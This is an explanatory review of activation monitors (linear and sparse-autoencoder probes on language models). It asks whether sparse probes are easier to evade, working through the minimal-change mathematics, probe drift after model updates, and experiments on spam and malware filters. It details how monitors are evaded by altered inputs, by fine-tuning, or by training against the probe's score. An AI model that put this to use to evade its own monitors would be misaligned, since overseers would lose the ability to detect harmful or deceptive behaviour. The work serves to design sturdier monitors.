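# Are Monitors That Read Only a Few Internal Features Easier to Evade?

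## Activation monitors, and what makes a probe sparse or dense

An activation monitor is a small classifier, called a probe, that reads a language model's internal state while the model processes a text and flags the text when its score passes a threshold. Developers build these monitors to catch harmful requests, deceptive answers and other behaviour that may not be apparent from the text alone. A dense probe puts weight on all or most of the numbers that make up the internal state at some point in the model. A sparse probe puts weight on only a handful of quantities, usually ones with a human-readable label such as "threats of violence". Sparse probes appeal mainly because people can inspect them more easily. They may also be easier to evade, since an evader has less to change, but this is not certain, and testing it requires careful definitions of "sparse" and "easier".

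### From activations to a flag

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own list of numbers, called the activation vector, h. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running sum is called the residual stream, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the central object of the architecture. Qwen3-8B, one of the open models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

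The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each coordinate of h by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

The monitor flags an example if its score exceeds a threshold T, and the amount by which the score exceeds T is the example's margin. To find w and b, a developer collects texts with known labels (for example, a few hundred harmful requests and as many harmless ones), records their activation vectors and runs logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a weighted sum to yes-or-no labels. The language model's own weights do not change. Because a text has many tokens and the operator wants one verdict, the monitor also needs a pooling rule, such as scoring only the last token, averaging over all tokens or taking the highest token score.

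Probes add little computation. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only addition is the probe's own arithmetic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models doing the same job, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

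### Ranking well and catching cases

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an operator has to pick one, so the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is more informative for that purpose. This is the share of harmful texts that score above a threshold T, where T is set so that the monitor flags, for instance, 1% of harmless texts.

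The two figures can differ widely. Suppose a monitor scores twenty harmless texts and four harmful ones. Eighteen of the harmless texts score below 3, and the other two score 8 and 9. The harmful texts score 4, 5, 6 and 7. The harmful text scores higher in 72 of the 80 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, so the AUROC is 0.90. A 5% false-positive rate allows one false alarm in twenty, so T must lie above 8 and the monitor catches none of the harmful texts. A 10% rate allows two false alarms, so T can drop to 3.5 and the monitor catches all four.

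Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a similar real case. The monitor read an AI agent's activations just after the agent had taken in a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction, and had to predict whether the agent would carry the instruction out. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 cases. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC ranks single attempts while each case groups ten of them, and Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion. The problem also appears, in milder form, in better-supported data from McKenzie and colleagues, whose best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Evasion depends on the threshold T, so a shift in scores that leaves the ranking nearly intact can still move many harmful texts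 below it.

### Sparse autoencoders

There is little reason to expect a sparse probe to work if it simply reads a few coordinates of h in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by spreading each concept over many coordinates, which is known as superposition, and that nothing in the residual stream ties a concept to one coordinate. Their own probes read neurons inside the layers instead, where single values are more likely to be meaningful. Much of the later work on sparse probes first converts h into features that are easier to interpret individually.

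The translator is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a latent. For the 4,096 coordinates of Qwen3-8B the *Qwen-Scope* dictionary has 65,536 latents. An SAE has two halves, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set out in a form that amounts to this:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

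ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a long list z of latent values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder adds up the dictionary's directions, weighted by the values in z, to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping the number of non-zero latents small. Afterwards, a person or another language model labels a latent by looking at texts on which it is active and writing down what they have in common.

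The function σ sets most latents to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest raw values and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets raw values below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Suppose four latents have raw values of 5.0, 3.1, 0.9 and 0.2. TopK set to keep two values keeps 5.0 and 3.1, and so does JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1.0. If the second value falls to 0.8, JumpReLU keeps only 5.0, while TopK keeps 5.0 and 0.9. Under either rule, a latent near the cut-off can drop abruptly to zero. Under TopK, a latent can also drop to zero because others have grown, even if its own raw value hasn't changed.

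Each latent's raw value is a weighted sum over the whole of h, so a probe with weight on ten latents still depends on all 4,096 coordinates. As long as the same latents stay active, the probe's score is a linear function of h, generally with a nonzero weight on every coordinate. Such a probe is sparse in the dictionary but dense in the activation vector. An evader who alters a text or the model cannot set latents one at a time.

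### Fitting a sparse probe

A k-sparse probe, in the definition of Gurnee and colleagues, is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. Finding the best k features among thousands is a computationally hard search problem, so in practice people rank the features by some simple measure and keep the top of the list. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, apply the recipe to SAE latents. They run the labelled texts through the model, take the activation vector at the last token and encode it. For each latent i they then compute

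d_i = | mean of z_i over positive texts − mean of z_i over negative texts |

They keep the k latents with the largest d_i and run logistic regression on those alone, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. A latent that averages 2.4 on threatening messages and 0.1 on others has a difference of 2.3 and ranks above one that averages 6.0 and 5.5, although the latter is far more active. They chose k = 16 for probes that a person can easily read and k = 128 for performance. (Across their 113 datasets the latent-based probes were on average somewhat less accurate than ordinary logistic regression on h.)

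The ranking scores each latent separately, so it can select two latents that respond to the same thing and leave out a pair that helps only in combination. In their more careful variants, Gurnee and colleagues use the mean difference only as a first filter. One of these variants then refits the probe repeatedly and drops the smallest weights each time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks latents by mutual information with the label instead of by mean difference, for probes with 1, 20 or 100 features.

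*Qwen-Scope* uses no regression. The Qwen Team picked up to ten latents that fire more often on toxic than on clean text, and flagged a text as toxic if any of them fired on any token. Since latent values are never negative, this is equivalent to taking each latent's maximum over the text, giving every chosen latent a weight of one and setting the threshold at zero. On English text, the rule's F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of toxic texts caught, was above 0.90.

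### What "sparse" refers to

An autoencoder is sparse when few of its latents are active on any one token, and a probe is sparse when few of its weights are nonzero. People also loosely call an explanation sparse when the labels of everything the probe reads fit on a short list. These properties don't always occur together. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-4o with about 512,000 latents, of which about 64 were active per token. Their standard probe read the maximum activation over the text of each of 1,000 latents, a tiny fraction of the dictionary but far more than anyone would want to check by hand. For detecting harassment, ten latents were competitive when training data was plentiful.

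Having few weights also doesn't guarantee that a probe's list of features is readable. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that removing the least interpretable latents from a classifier does not ensure that the rest are interpretable. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" still got a high score in an automated test. An operator who trusted that label would be wrong about what the monitor responds to.

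The relevant measure for evasion is the number of non-zero probe weights, so "sparse probe" should refer only to a probe with few of them. Even this count is misleading if one weight is much larger than the others, because a probe with a thousand non-zero weights then behaves much like a probe with one.

### Why anyone wants a sparse probe

The strongest reason to use a sparse probe is that people can inspect it. In *Qwen-Scope*, an operator can trace every positive verdict to a latent, a layer and a token. Labels on the latents can also expose a bad probe before it does damage. Kantamneni and colleagues examined an eight-latent probe for sentences containing the phrase "living room", which did poorly when the language of the text changed. According to its label, one of the latents responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent with the most relevant label raised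 the probe's AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024. A dense probe has 4,096 unlabeled weights, so it can't be inspected this way.

Another attraction is that the method needs little data. The Qwen Team started with 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples per language and kept about 99% of the performance with a tenth of them. This result compares the method only with its own performance on the full data. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and found no average gain from adding latent-based probes to a set of conventional ones.

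Sparse and dense probes both take little compute compared with a second language model, but dense probes take less. A dense linear probe on Qwen3-8B needs 4,096 multiplications per token. A sparse probe that reads sixteen latents needs sixteen times as many if each latent can be computed separately, as JumpReLU allows. TopK selects the largest raw values, so all of them must be computed first, which takes about 268 million multiplications. That is still only a few per cent of what the model itself performs for the same token.

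### Evasion, error and drift

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, defines evasion as manipulating input data to get past a trained classifier at test time. For activation monitors, the definition must also cover changes to the model's weights. A monitor is evaded when changes to the inputs or weights bring its score below the threshold while the monitored behaviour persists. If someone rewords a request for malware until it is a request for a recipe, the monitor is correct not to flag it. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) applies the same condition to malicious PDF files, which must look benign to the filter after they are altered and still do harm. The paper also distinguishes changes to the real object from changes a researcher makes directly to the features. Changing the features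 directly is simpler, but the result may not correspond to any real file or text.

In an ordinary error, the monitor misses a harmful text that nobody altered to evade it, perhaps because the training examples contained no similar texts.

Drift is harder to tell from evasion, because in both cases a probe that used to work stops working. Drift is a shift in a model's activations, after an update not aimed at evasion, that leaves an old probe misaligned. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained dense linear probes on two models, froze the probes and then updated the models in routine ways. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of the comparisons after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and in 1.9% of those after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Probes refitted on the updated models recovered most of the loss,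 so most of the information was still there but had moved. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) also froze the threshold. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst of their 18 main comparisons, although AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. None of these updates was meant to evade a monitor, so an experiment that fine-tunes a model to escape its monitor needs a control with ordinary fine-tuning to separate drift from evasion.

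### The question

The evidence covers three kinds of pressure on a monitor. The first is altered inputs, which change the text but not the model or the probe. The second is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on ordinary data or on data chosen to stop the monitor from firing. The third is training that uses the monitor's score, for example by penalising the model whenever the probe fires. This favours whatever lowers the score, which may be better behaviour or the same behaviour with different activations.

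Under any of these, the main question is which kind of probe fails first under the same pressure when both are equally accurate on untouched data. If they start with different accuracy, the effect of sparsity is hard to isolate. Suppose a dense probe drops from 90% detection to 60%, and a sparse one from 70% to 55%. The sparse probe has lost less but ends up worse, and nobody can tell from these figures whether sparsity harmed it. A probe fails first if less pressure brings its detection rate, at a fixed false-positive rate, below an agreed level. The pressure has to be measured on something both probes share, such as edits to the text, training steps or distance in the activation vector h. A limit of one unit of change per latent would be meaningless for a dense probe, which reads no latents.

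## How much change flips a sparse or a dense classifier, in theory

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the smallest change that brings a score down to the threshold. The result depends on how the change is measured, and sparse classifiers are easier to evade than dense ones on some measures and harder on others. The calculation assumes the evader knows the weights and can alter each feature separately. That assumption is reasonable for someone rewriting an email to get past a word-counting spam filter, but it fits an activation monitor less well, because changing the text or the model changes many internal features at once.

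### The least change that reaches the threshold

A linear classifier gives an example the score w·x + b, where x is the list of features it reads. A harmful example with margin m scores m above the threshold. If the evader changes its features by δ, the score changes by w·δ, so it reaches the threshold when w·δ = −m. Many δ satisfy this equation, and which is smallest depends on the type of change budget. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, an ℓ2 budget limits their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and an ℓ∞ budget limits the largest single change.

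Under an ℓ1 budget, a unit of change costs the same on any feature, so the evader should spend all of it on the feature with the largest weight. Under an ℓ∞ budget, once one feature has moved by some amount, all the others can move by the same amount at no extra cost. The evader therefore moves every feature equally, each against the sign of its weight. The best plan under an ℓ2 budget lies in between and moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The least changes are

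ℓ1: m / max |wᵢ|

ℓ2: m / √(Σ wᵢ²)

ℓ∞: m / Σ |wᵢ|

Each denominator is the dual norm of w for that budget, the largest value w·δ can reach when δ has size 1. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) uses the same fact to calculate how far an adversary can push a linear prediction. Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p with 1/p + 1/q = 1, proves that no smaller change can flip the classifier, and the three plans above reach this limit exactly. Multiplying the weights, the constant and the threshold by ten doesn't alter the required change, because the margin and the dual norm both grow tenfold.

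### Two weights against a hundred

Suppose there are a hundred features, each equal to 1 on a harmful text and 0 on a harmless one. A sparse probe averages two of them, with weights of 0.5, and a dense probe averages all hundred, with weights of 0.01. Both probes score 1 on the harmful text, so with a threshold of 0.5, both have a margin of 0.5.

Under the ℓ1 budget, evading the sparse probe takes a total change of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, equivalent to switching off one feature. Evading the dense probe takes 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, or fifty features switched off. Under the ℓ2 budget, the evader lowers every feature the probe reads by 0.5, which is a distance of 0.71 for two features and 5 for a hundred. Under the ℓ∞ budget, both probes take a change of 0.5. The sparse probe is therefore fifty times easier to evade under ℓ1, about seven times easier under ℓ2 and no easier under ℓ∞. In general, evading a probe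 with k equal weights of 1/k takes changes of km, √k·m and m under the three budgets.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, discuss when each of the first two budgets is realistic. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, which suggests ℓ1. Someone altering an image may prefer a faint blur over many pixels to a few conspicuous dots, which suggests ℓ2. They also define a measure of weight evenness for a classifier with d features:

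E = Σ |wᵢ| / (d · max |wᵢ|)

E is 1 when all weights have the same absolute size and 1/d when only one weight is non-zero. With d = 100, it is 1 for the dense probe above and 0.02 for the sparse one. The product d·E equals the least ℓ1 change divided by the least ℓ∞ change, which is 50 / 0.5 = 100 for the dense probe and 1 / 0.5 = 2 for the sparse probe. Evenness therefore measures how large the total change needed to evade a classifier is relative to the largest single change needed, and it does not depend on the margin.

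The measure also assumes that features can move in both directions. As Demontis and colleagues point out, this fails for malicious PDF files, where adding keywords is easy but removing them may break the file. If features can only increase, only negative weights help the evader. A probe with no negative weights is then impossible to evade, however uneven its weights are. If a probe has ninety-nine equal positive weights and one large negative weight, the feature with the negative weight is an obvious weak point.

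### What a penalty on the weights protects against

Training normally settles the weights by minimising the errors on labelled examples plus a penalty on the size of the weights, a practice known as regularisation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that such a penalty is equivalent to preparing for altered data. Support vector machines are linear classifiers trained on the hinge loss, which is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary by at least 1 and grows in a straight line below that. Imagine an adversary who may shift the training examples, as long as the sizes of all the shifts add up to no more than c. A developer who wants the lowest loss after the worst such shift has to minimise

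c‖w‖ + total hinge loss on the unaltered examples

where ‖w‖ is the dual of the norm that measures the shifts. The reason is fairly simple. Shifting a misclassified example by c, in the worst direction, raises its loss by exactly c‖w‖, and dividing the shift among several examples gains the adversary nothing. The proof by Xu and colleagues needs at least one misclassified example, so it covers training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly.

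Demontis and colleagues use this result to match each type of evader with a penalty on the classifier's weights. A penalty on the largest weight protects against ℓ1 changes and tends to make the weights equal. The ordinary ℓ2 penalty protects against ℓ2 changes. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights protects against ℓ∞ changes, and is also the one that sets many weights to zero. The usual way of making a probe sparse therefore protects against small changes to every feature but offers little protection against a large change to one of them. Demontis and colleagues propose a mixed penalty, (1 − ρ)·Σ|wᵢ| + ρ·max|wᵢ|, in which a larger ρ gives up some sparsity for more protection against ℓ1 changes.

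The theorem covers the hinge loss and a limit on the total change across the training set. But most probes use logistic regression, and an evader can put all of that change into one text. The pairing of norms is still the right guide, because it also follows from the formulas for a single example.

### When extra weights make a probe weaker

The hundred features above were all equally informative, which favors the dense probe. Suppose instead that only one feature is informative. Flipping a probe with a weight of 1 on that feature and a margin of 0.5 takes a change of 0.5 under all three budgets. Now suppose that training on too few examples also puts weights of 0.05 on ninety-nine uninformative features, which add nothing to the margin. The evader can now make small changes to those features too. The absolute weights sum to 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the least ℓ∞ change falls to 0.5 / 5.95,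 or about 0.08.

| Weights | Least ℓ1 change | Least ℓ2 change | Least ℓ∞ change | Evenness (d = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| A hundred of 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| One of 1 and ninety-nine of 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The additional weights raise evenness from 0.01 to 0.06 without making the probe harder to evade on any measure. In general, removing a weight that adds nothing to the margin can't make a probe easier to evade, because it can't increase any of the three denominators. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an additional feature makes the probe harder to evade only if it adds more margin per unit of weight than the existing features do on average. In the first example, every feature added 0.5 per unit of weight, so adding more features made no difference.

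Weakly informative features are a harder case because they improve accuracy. Ribeiro and Schön consider d features, each equal to y/√d plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where y is the quantity to predict. The best predictor gives each feature a weight of 1/√d, and its mean squared error is 1/d, which goes to zero as features are added. But the absolute weights sum to √d. With 100 features, nudging each by 0.1 moves the prediction by 1. With 10,000 features, the same nudge moves it by 10, even though the mean squared error on untouched data is a hundred times smaller.

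Part of this effect comes from the choice of units. At 10,000 features, each one is typically about 0.01 in size, so a nudge of 0.1 is about ten times as large as the feature it changes. If the nudge shrinks in proportion to the features, the prediction moves by 1 in both cases. Ribeiro and Schön point out that dividing all features by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged but makes a nudge of fixed size more powerful. The same problem affects SAE latents, whose typical values differ widely. One unit of change may exceed the whole normal range of one latent but be a minor fluctuation in another.

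How the weights are fitted also matters. When there are more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest ℓ2 norm. For independent features of equal variance, Ribeiro and Schön show that this norm falls as features are added, so the predictor becomes more robust to ℓ2 changes. But the sum of absolute weights doesn't fall with it, and in their simulations the error under ℓ∞ changes gets worse. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) attributes such failures to training that keeps one norm small while the evader exploits another. In that case, the paper's upper bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of features.

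Training against altered inputs can lead to sparse weights. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), models trained this way put weight on only a few features that were strongly correlated with the label, while ordinary training also used very weakly correlated ones. Past a certain point, adding weak features raised ordinary accuracy and lowered robustness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a class of models and attributes the whole trade-off between accuracy and robustness to features that are useful but not robust. Linear results don't necessarily carry over to deep networks. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) found that non-linear networks with many zero weights resisted both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes better than dense ones, until they became so sparse that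 they lost capacity.

### Sparse signals and sparse weights

Sparsity in the data, rather than in the classifier, can also be a defence. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that a natural image of N pixels can often be written as a combination of only K patterns from a suitable set, with K much smaller than N. The defence rewrites each image in terms of the patterns in this set, keeps the K largest coefficients, sets the rest to zero and passes the result to a linear classifier, which may have weight on every pixel.

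An evader with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can normally move the score by up to ε·Σ|wᵢ| by changing each pixel by ε in the right direction. This change is spread over all N patterns, but the defence keeps only K of them. For classifiers with random weights, Marzi and colleagues prove that the effect shrinks to about K/N of its undefended size if the evader ignores the defence. If the evader takes the defence into account, the effect still shrinks to the order of K/N, apart from factors that grow like powers of log N. In their test on handwritten digits, a change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, cut an undefended classifier's accuracy at telling 3s from 7s from 98.2% to zero. When the defence kept 2% of the coefficients, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point against an evader who ignored the defence and four points against one who took it into account.

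The proof requires the altered image to keep the same K patterns. This is guaranteed if the smallest kept coefficient is larger than 2Mε, where M is the largest sum of absolute entries in any pattern. When a kept coefficient is close to the cut-off, a small change can replace it with another.

The result doesn't carry over directly to probes on SAE latents, although a TopK autoencoder also discards small values. The proof needs patterns at right angles to one another, and 65,536 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions can't all be at right angles. More importantly, the protection comes from discarding part of the change before it reaches any classifier. A dense probe that reads the autoencoder's output would also be protected, so the result gives no reason to prefer a probe with few weights.

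### Features that share a cause

The advantage of the hundred even weights depended on the evader having to change each feature separately. Suppose instead that all hundred features respond to a single upstream quantity, such as how explicitly a text mentions a weapon, and that lowering this quantity by t lowers each feature by t. The dense probe's score then falls by 100 × 0.01 × t = t. Lowering the upstream quantity by 0.5 is therefore enough to flip the dense probe, the same change that flips a probe reading only one of the features.

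Ribeiro and Schön use a model with this structure, x = Wz + u, in which many observed features x are noisy readings of a few hidden quantities z. In their analysis the adversary still changes x directly. If the evader has to change z instead, the weights that matter are Wᵀw, which give each hidden quantity the sum of the weights of the features it moves. Suppose the hundred features form ten groups of ten, and each group has its own cause. The dense probe then behaves like a probe with ten weights of 0.1. The smallest ℓ1 change that flips it falls from 50 to 5, and the smallest ℓ2 change falls from 5 to about 1.6. If all hundred features share one cause, both fall to 0.5, and the sparse probe is harder to evade than the dense one as long as the sparse probe's two features have separate causes.

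Activation monitors are likely to face this problem, because the model computes all the features from the same text. A dictionary may also contain several latents for slightly different versions of one idea, and these will tend to rise and fall together. Xu and colleagues note that standard regularisation in effect assumes that disturbances are "spherical", or equally likely in every direction. This is false when features move together, and a penalty that matches how they move would work better. The number of independent causes behind a probe's features is therefore more informative than the number of features, but nobody can determine it from the weights.

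### Sparse in which basis?

Whether a classifier's weights are sparse or dense depends on the choice of features. For example, if a classifier in two dimensions has weights (1, 0), rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes them to about (0.71, 0.71). The classifier is the same, but it now has two non-zero weights instead of one. Its ℓ2 norm is still 1, since rotation preserves length, while the sum of its absolute weights has risen from 1 to about 1.41.

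*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) gives exact formulas for the smallest input change that flips a linear classifier with weights u on linear features Wx. The classifier's score depends on the input x through the combined weights Wᵀu. If the score is m away from the decision threshold, the smallest change is m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm and m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm. Neither formula includes the number of non-zero entries in u.

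The formula applies to a sparse probe on SAE latents as long as the same latents stay active, because its score is then linear in h. The probe's direction g in activation space is the sum of its latents' encoder directions, each multiplied by the probe's weight on that latent. Under an ℓ2 budget on h, the smallest change that flips the probe is m / ‖g‖₂, so a probe with ten latents is not inherently easier to flip than one with a thousand.

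The least change is the margin divided by the length of g, which depends on the angles between the encoder directions. Suppose two latents have encoder directions of length 1 and probe weights of 1, and the margin is 1. If the directions are at right angles, g has length 1.41 and the least change is 0.71. If their cosine is 0.9, so they point nearly the same way, g has length 1.95 and the least change is 0.51. If their cosine is −0.9, they nearly cancel and the least change is 2.24. In practice the margin won't stay fixed, because latents whose directions point the same way also tend to be active together, which raises the margin.

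A dense probe has one advantage under this budget. On texts that activate the same latents, a dense probe with g as its weights would be identical to the sparse one. So if training gives the dense probe the largest possible ℓ2 margin on those texts, its worst case among them must be at least as good as the sparse probe's. This guarantee does not extend to new texts, on which a probe with thousands of free weights may generalise worse.

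Steunou and colleagues argue that a sparse W makes the classifier more robust under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. The case for ℓ∞ is sound. If a single feature reads a 784-pixel image with weights whose ℓ2 norm is 1, the absolute values of the weights sum to 28 when they are spread evenly, but to only 2 when there are four weights of 0.5. At the same margin, an evader must therefore make per-pixel changes fourteen times larger to flip the sparse version. But both versions have the same ℓ2 norm, so sparsity by itself doesn't help under an ℓ2 budget. Steunou and colleagues' own formulation fixes the ℓ2 norm of every row of W at 1, so their general claim for ℓ2 seems too strong. The ℓ∞ benefit also doesn't carry over to typical SAE latents, because their encoder directions have weight on most coordinates of h.

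All this holds only while the active latents stay the same. Consider a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1.0, a current value of 1.02 and a probe weight of 0.5, and let the margin be 0.5. If the latent's raw value falls by 0.03, it drops below the threshold, its output goes from 1.02 to zero, and the score falls by 0.51, which is enough to flip the classifier. The linear formula would require a fall of 1. A dense linear probe on h has no such jumps. However, a latent's value can't fall below zero, so the evader can remove no more than its current contribution, whereas a coordinate of h has no such floor.

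*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) identifies a related problem with an earlier bound for neural networks, which depends on the smallest value in each layer before the activation function. Because that value can be arbitrarily close to zero, the bound is nearly useless. For language models, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that current SAEs are too sensitive to altered inputs to be reliable monitoring tools, so one cannot assume that the set of active latents stays fixed.

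### From features back to inputs

An evader who works on text or images has to find an input that produces the desired change in features. One way to bound how hard this is comes from research on concept-bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, such as "curved beak", and then choose a class from those concepts alone. The second step is usually linear, so it is much like a probe on labelled latents.

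Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, assumes that the step from image to concepts is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by some distance never moves the concepts by more than L times that distance. Turned around, this gives a lower limit:

input change ≥ concept change / L

If the evader needs a concept change of 0.71 and L is 2, the input must change by at least 0.35. If L is 50, the minimum is only 0.014. A small L therefore guarantees that small input changes will fail, but a large L doesn't settle whether they will succeed. The bound doesn't show that a change just above the minimum will work, or that any valid input produces the required concepts.

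It also doesn't show which of two concept changes is easier to bring about. Suppose an input step of 1 in one direction moves the first concept by 10, and an equal step in another direction moves the second concept by 0.1. Changing the first concept by 1 takes an input change of 0.1, while changing the second by only 0.5 takes an input change of 5. This example satisfies the stated assumptions but contradicts Sridhar's later claim that larger concept changes always need larger input changes. For the same reason, a sparse probe that takes a smaller feature change to flip than a dense one may still be harder to evade, if its few features are hard to move.

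SAE latents pose a further problem because they drop suddenly to zero at their cut-offs. No finite L covers these jumps, so the bound applies only between them. For text, we also have to decide how to measure distance between inputs, since words don't vary continuously.

### Certificates for a number of flipped concepts

Another measure is the number of concepts an evader must flip from present to absent or the reverse. For a linear probe on yes-or-no features, one can count the flips, starting with the features that contribute most to the score. The probe with two weights of 0.5 reaches the threshold after one flip, and the probe with a hundred weights of 0.01 reaches it after fifty. This counting method does not work for nonlinear classifiers.

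Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use randomised smoothing instead. They make many copies of an example, flip each concept in each copy with a small probability ρ, and let the classifier vote on the copies. A large enough majority proves that flipping any Δ or fewer concepts cannot change the winner.

Suppose there are two classes, ρ = 0.1, and the evader flips one concept. The random noise leaves that concept alone in 90% of copies. If the winning class has 95% of the votes before the flip, then in the worst case it has all the votes from those copies and half the votes from the other 10%. After the flip, the noise restores the concept's original value in only 10% of copies, so the winner's share falls to 10% plus half of 90%, or 55%, which is still enough to win. By the same calculation, the certificate needs a vote share above 94.4% for one flip and above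 99.4% for two. With ρ = 0.3, these requirements fall to 78.6% and 90%, but more noise also makes it harder for any class to win by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues count votes from a sample of 1,000 copies, so they apply the test to cautious estimates of the shares, with 95% confidence overall.

They use Gaussian noise to obtain a similar certificate for ℓ2 changes. Neither version requires the classifier to be smooth, so both allow jumps like those of an SAE. However, the guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the original classifier.

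Zhang and colleagues applied these methods to concept-bottleneck models and to ordinary classifiers with the same image-processing network. They flipped concepts inside an image generator and gave both classifiers the resulting pictures. On bird images with fifteen concepts, flipping one at random changed 45.0% of the bottleneck model's predictions and 42.7% of the ordinary model's. Flipping five changed 80.1% and 77.7%, and only the five-flip difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of these changes may have been correct, since a bird with five altered attributes could belong to another species. On an easier dataset, both models changed fewer than 1% of their predictions after five flips. The certificates showed no consistent advantage for either kind of model.

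When an adversary chose the changes, the bottleneck model was better than the ordinary model at resisting changes to the generator's continuous input but worse at resisting changes to the concepts. Adding concepts didn't reliably make it more stable. With 27 concepts, it was marginally more stable than the ordinary model at the largest number of flips on the easier dataset, but with 36 it was less stable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the additional concepts may have been correlated or unevenly useful.

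## Experiments on spam and malware filters

Spam and malware filters nearly satisfy the assumptions behind the formulas for linear classifiers. Their features are words in an email or keywords in a file, an evader can change them one at a time, and the number of changes is a reasonable measure of effort. In most experiments, filters with even weights were harder to evade than filters with a few dominant weights when the evader knew the filter and could change only a few features. Weight evenness was less useful for judging how secure a particular filter was.

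### Five penalties on the same data

Demontis and colleagues tested their pairing of penalties and evaders on two filters. The spam filter read 200 features, each recording whether a certain word appeared in the email. They chose the words most informative about whether an email was spam, using the first 5,000 messages of a public collection of about 75,000. The malware filter read 114 features of a PDF file, each counting how often a keyword occurred. For each filter, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples at random, trained on half and tested on the other half. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

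All the classifiers were support vector machines (SVMs) that differed only in the penalty on their weights. The standard version penalises the sum of squared weights. The others penalised the largest weight, the sum of absolute weights, a mixture of absolute and squared weights (the elastic net), or a mixture of absolute weights and the largest weight (the octagonal penalty). The simulated evader knew every weight and could change up to a set number of features in each malicious test example. Demontis and colleagues plotted performance against that number, using only the part of the ROC curve with false-positive rates up to 10%.

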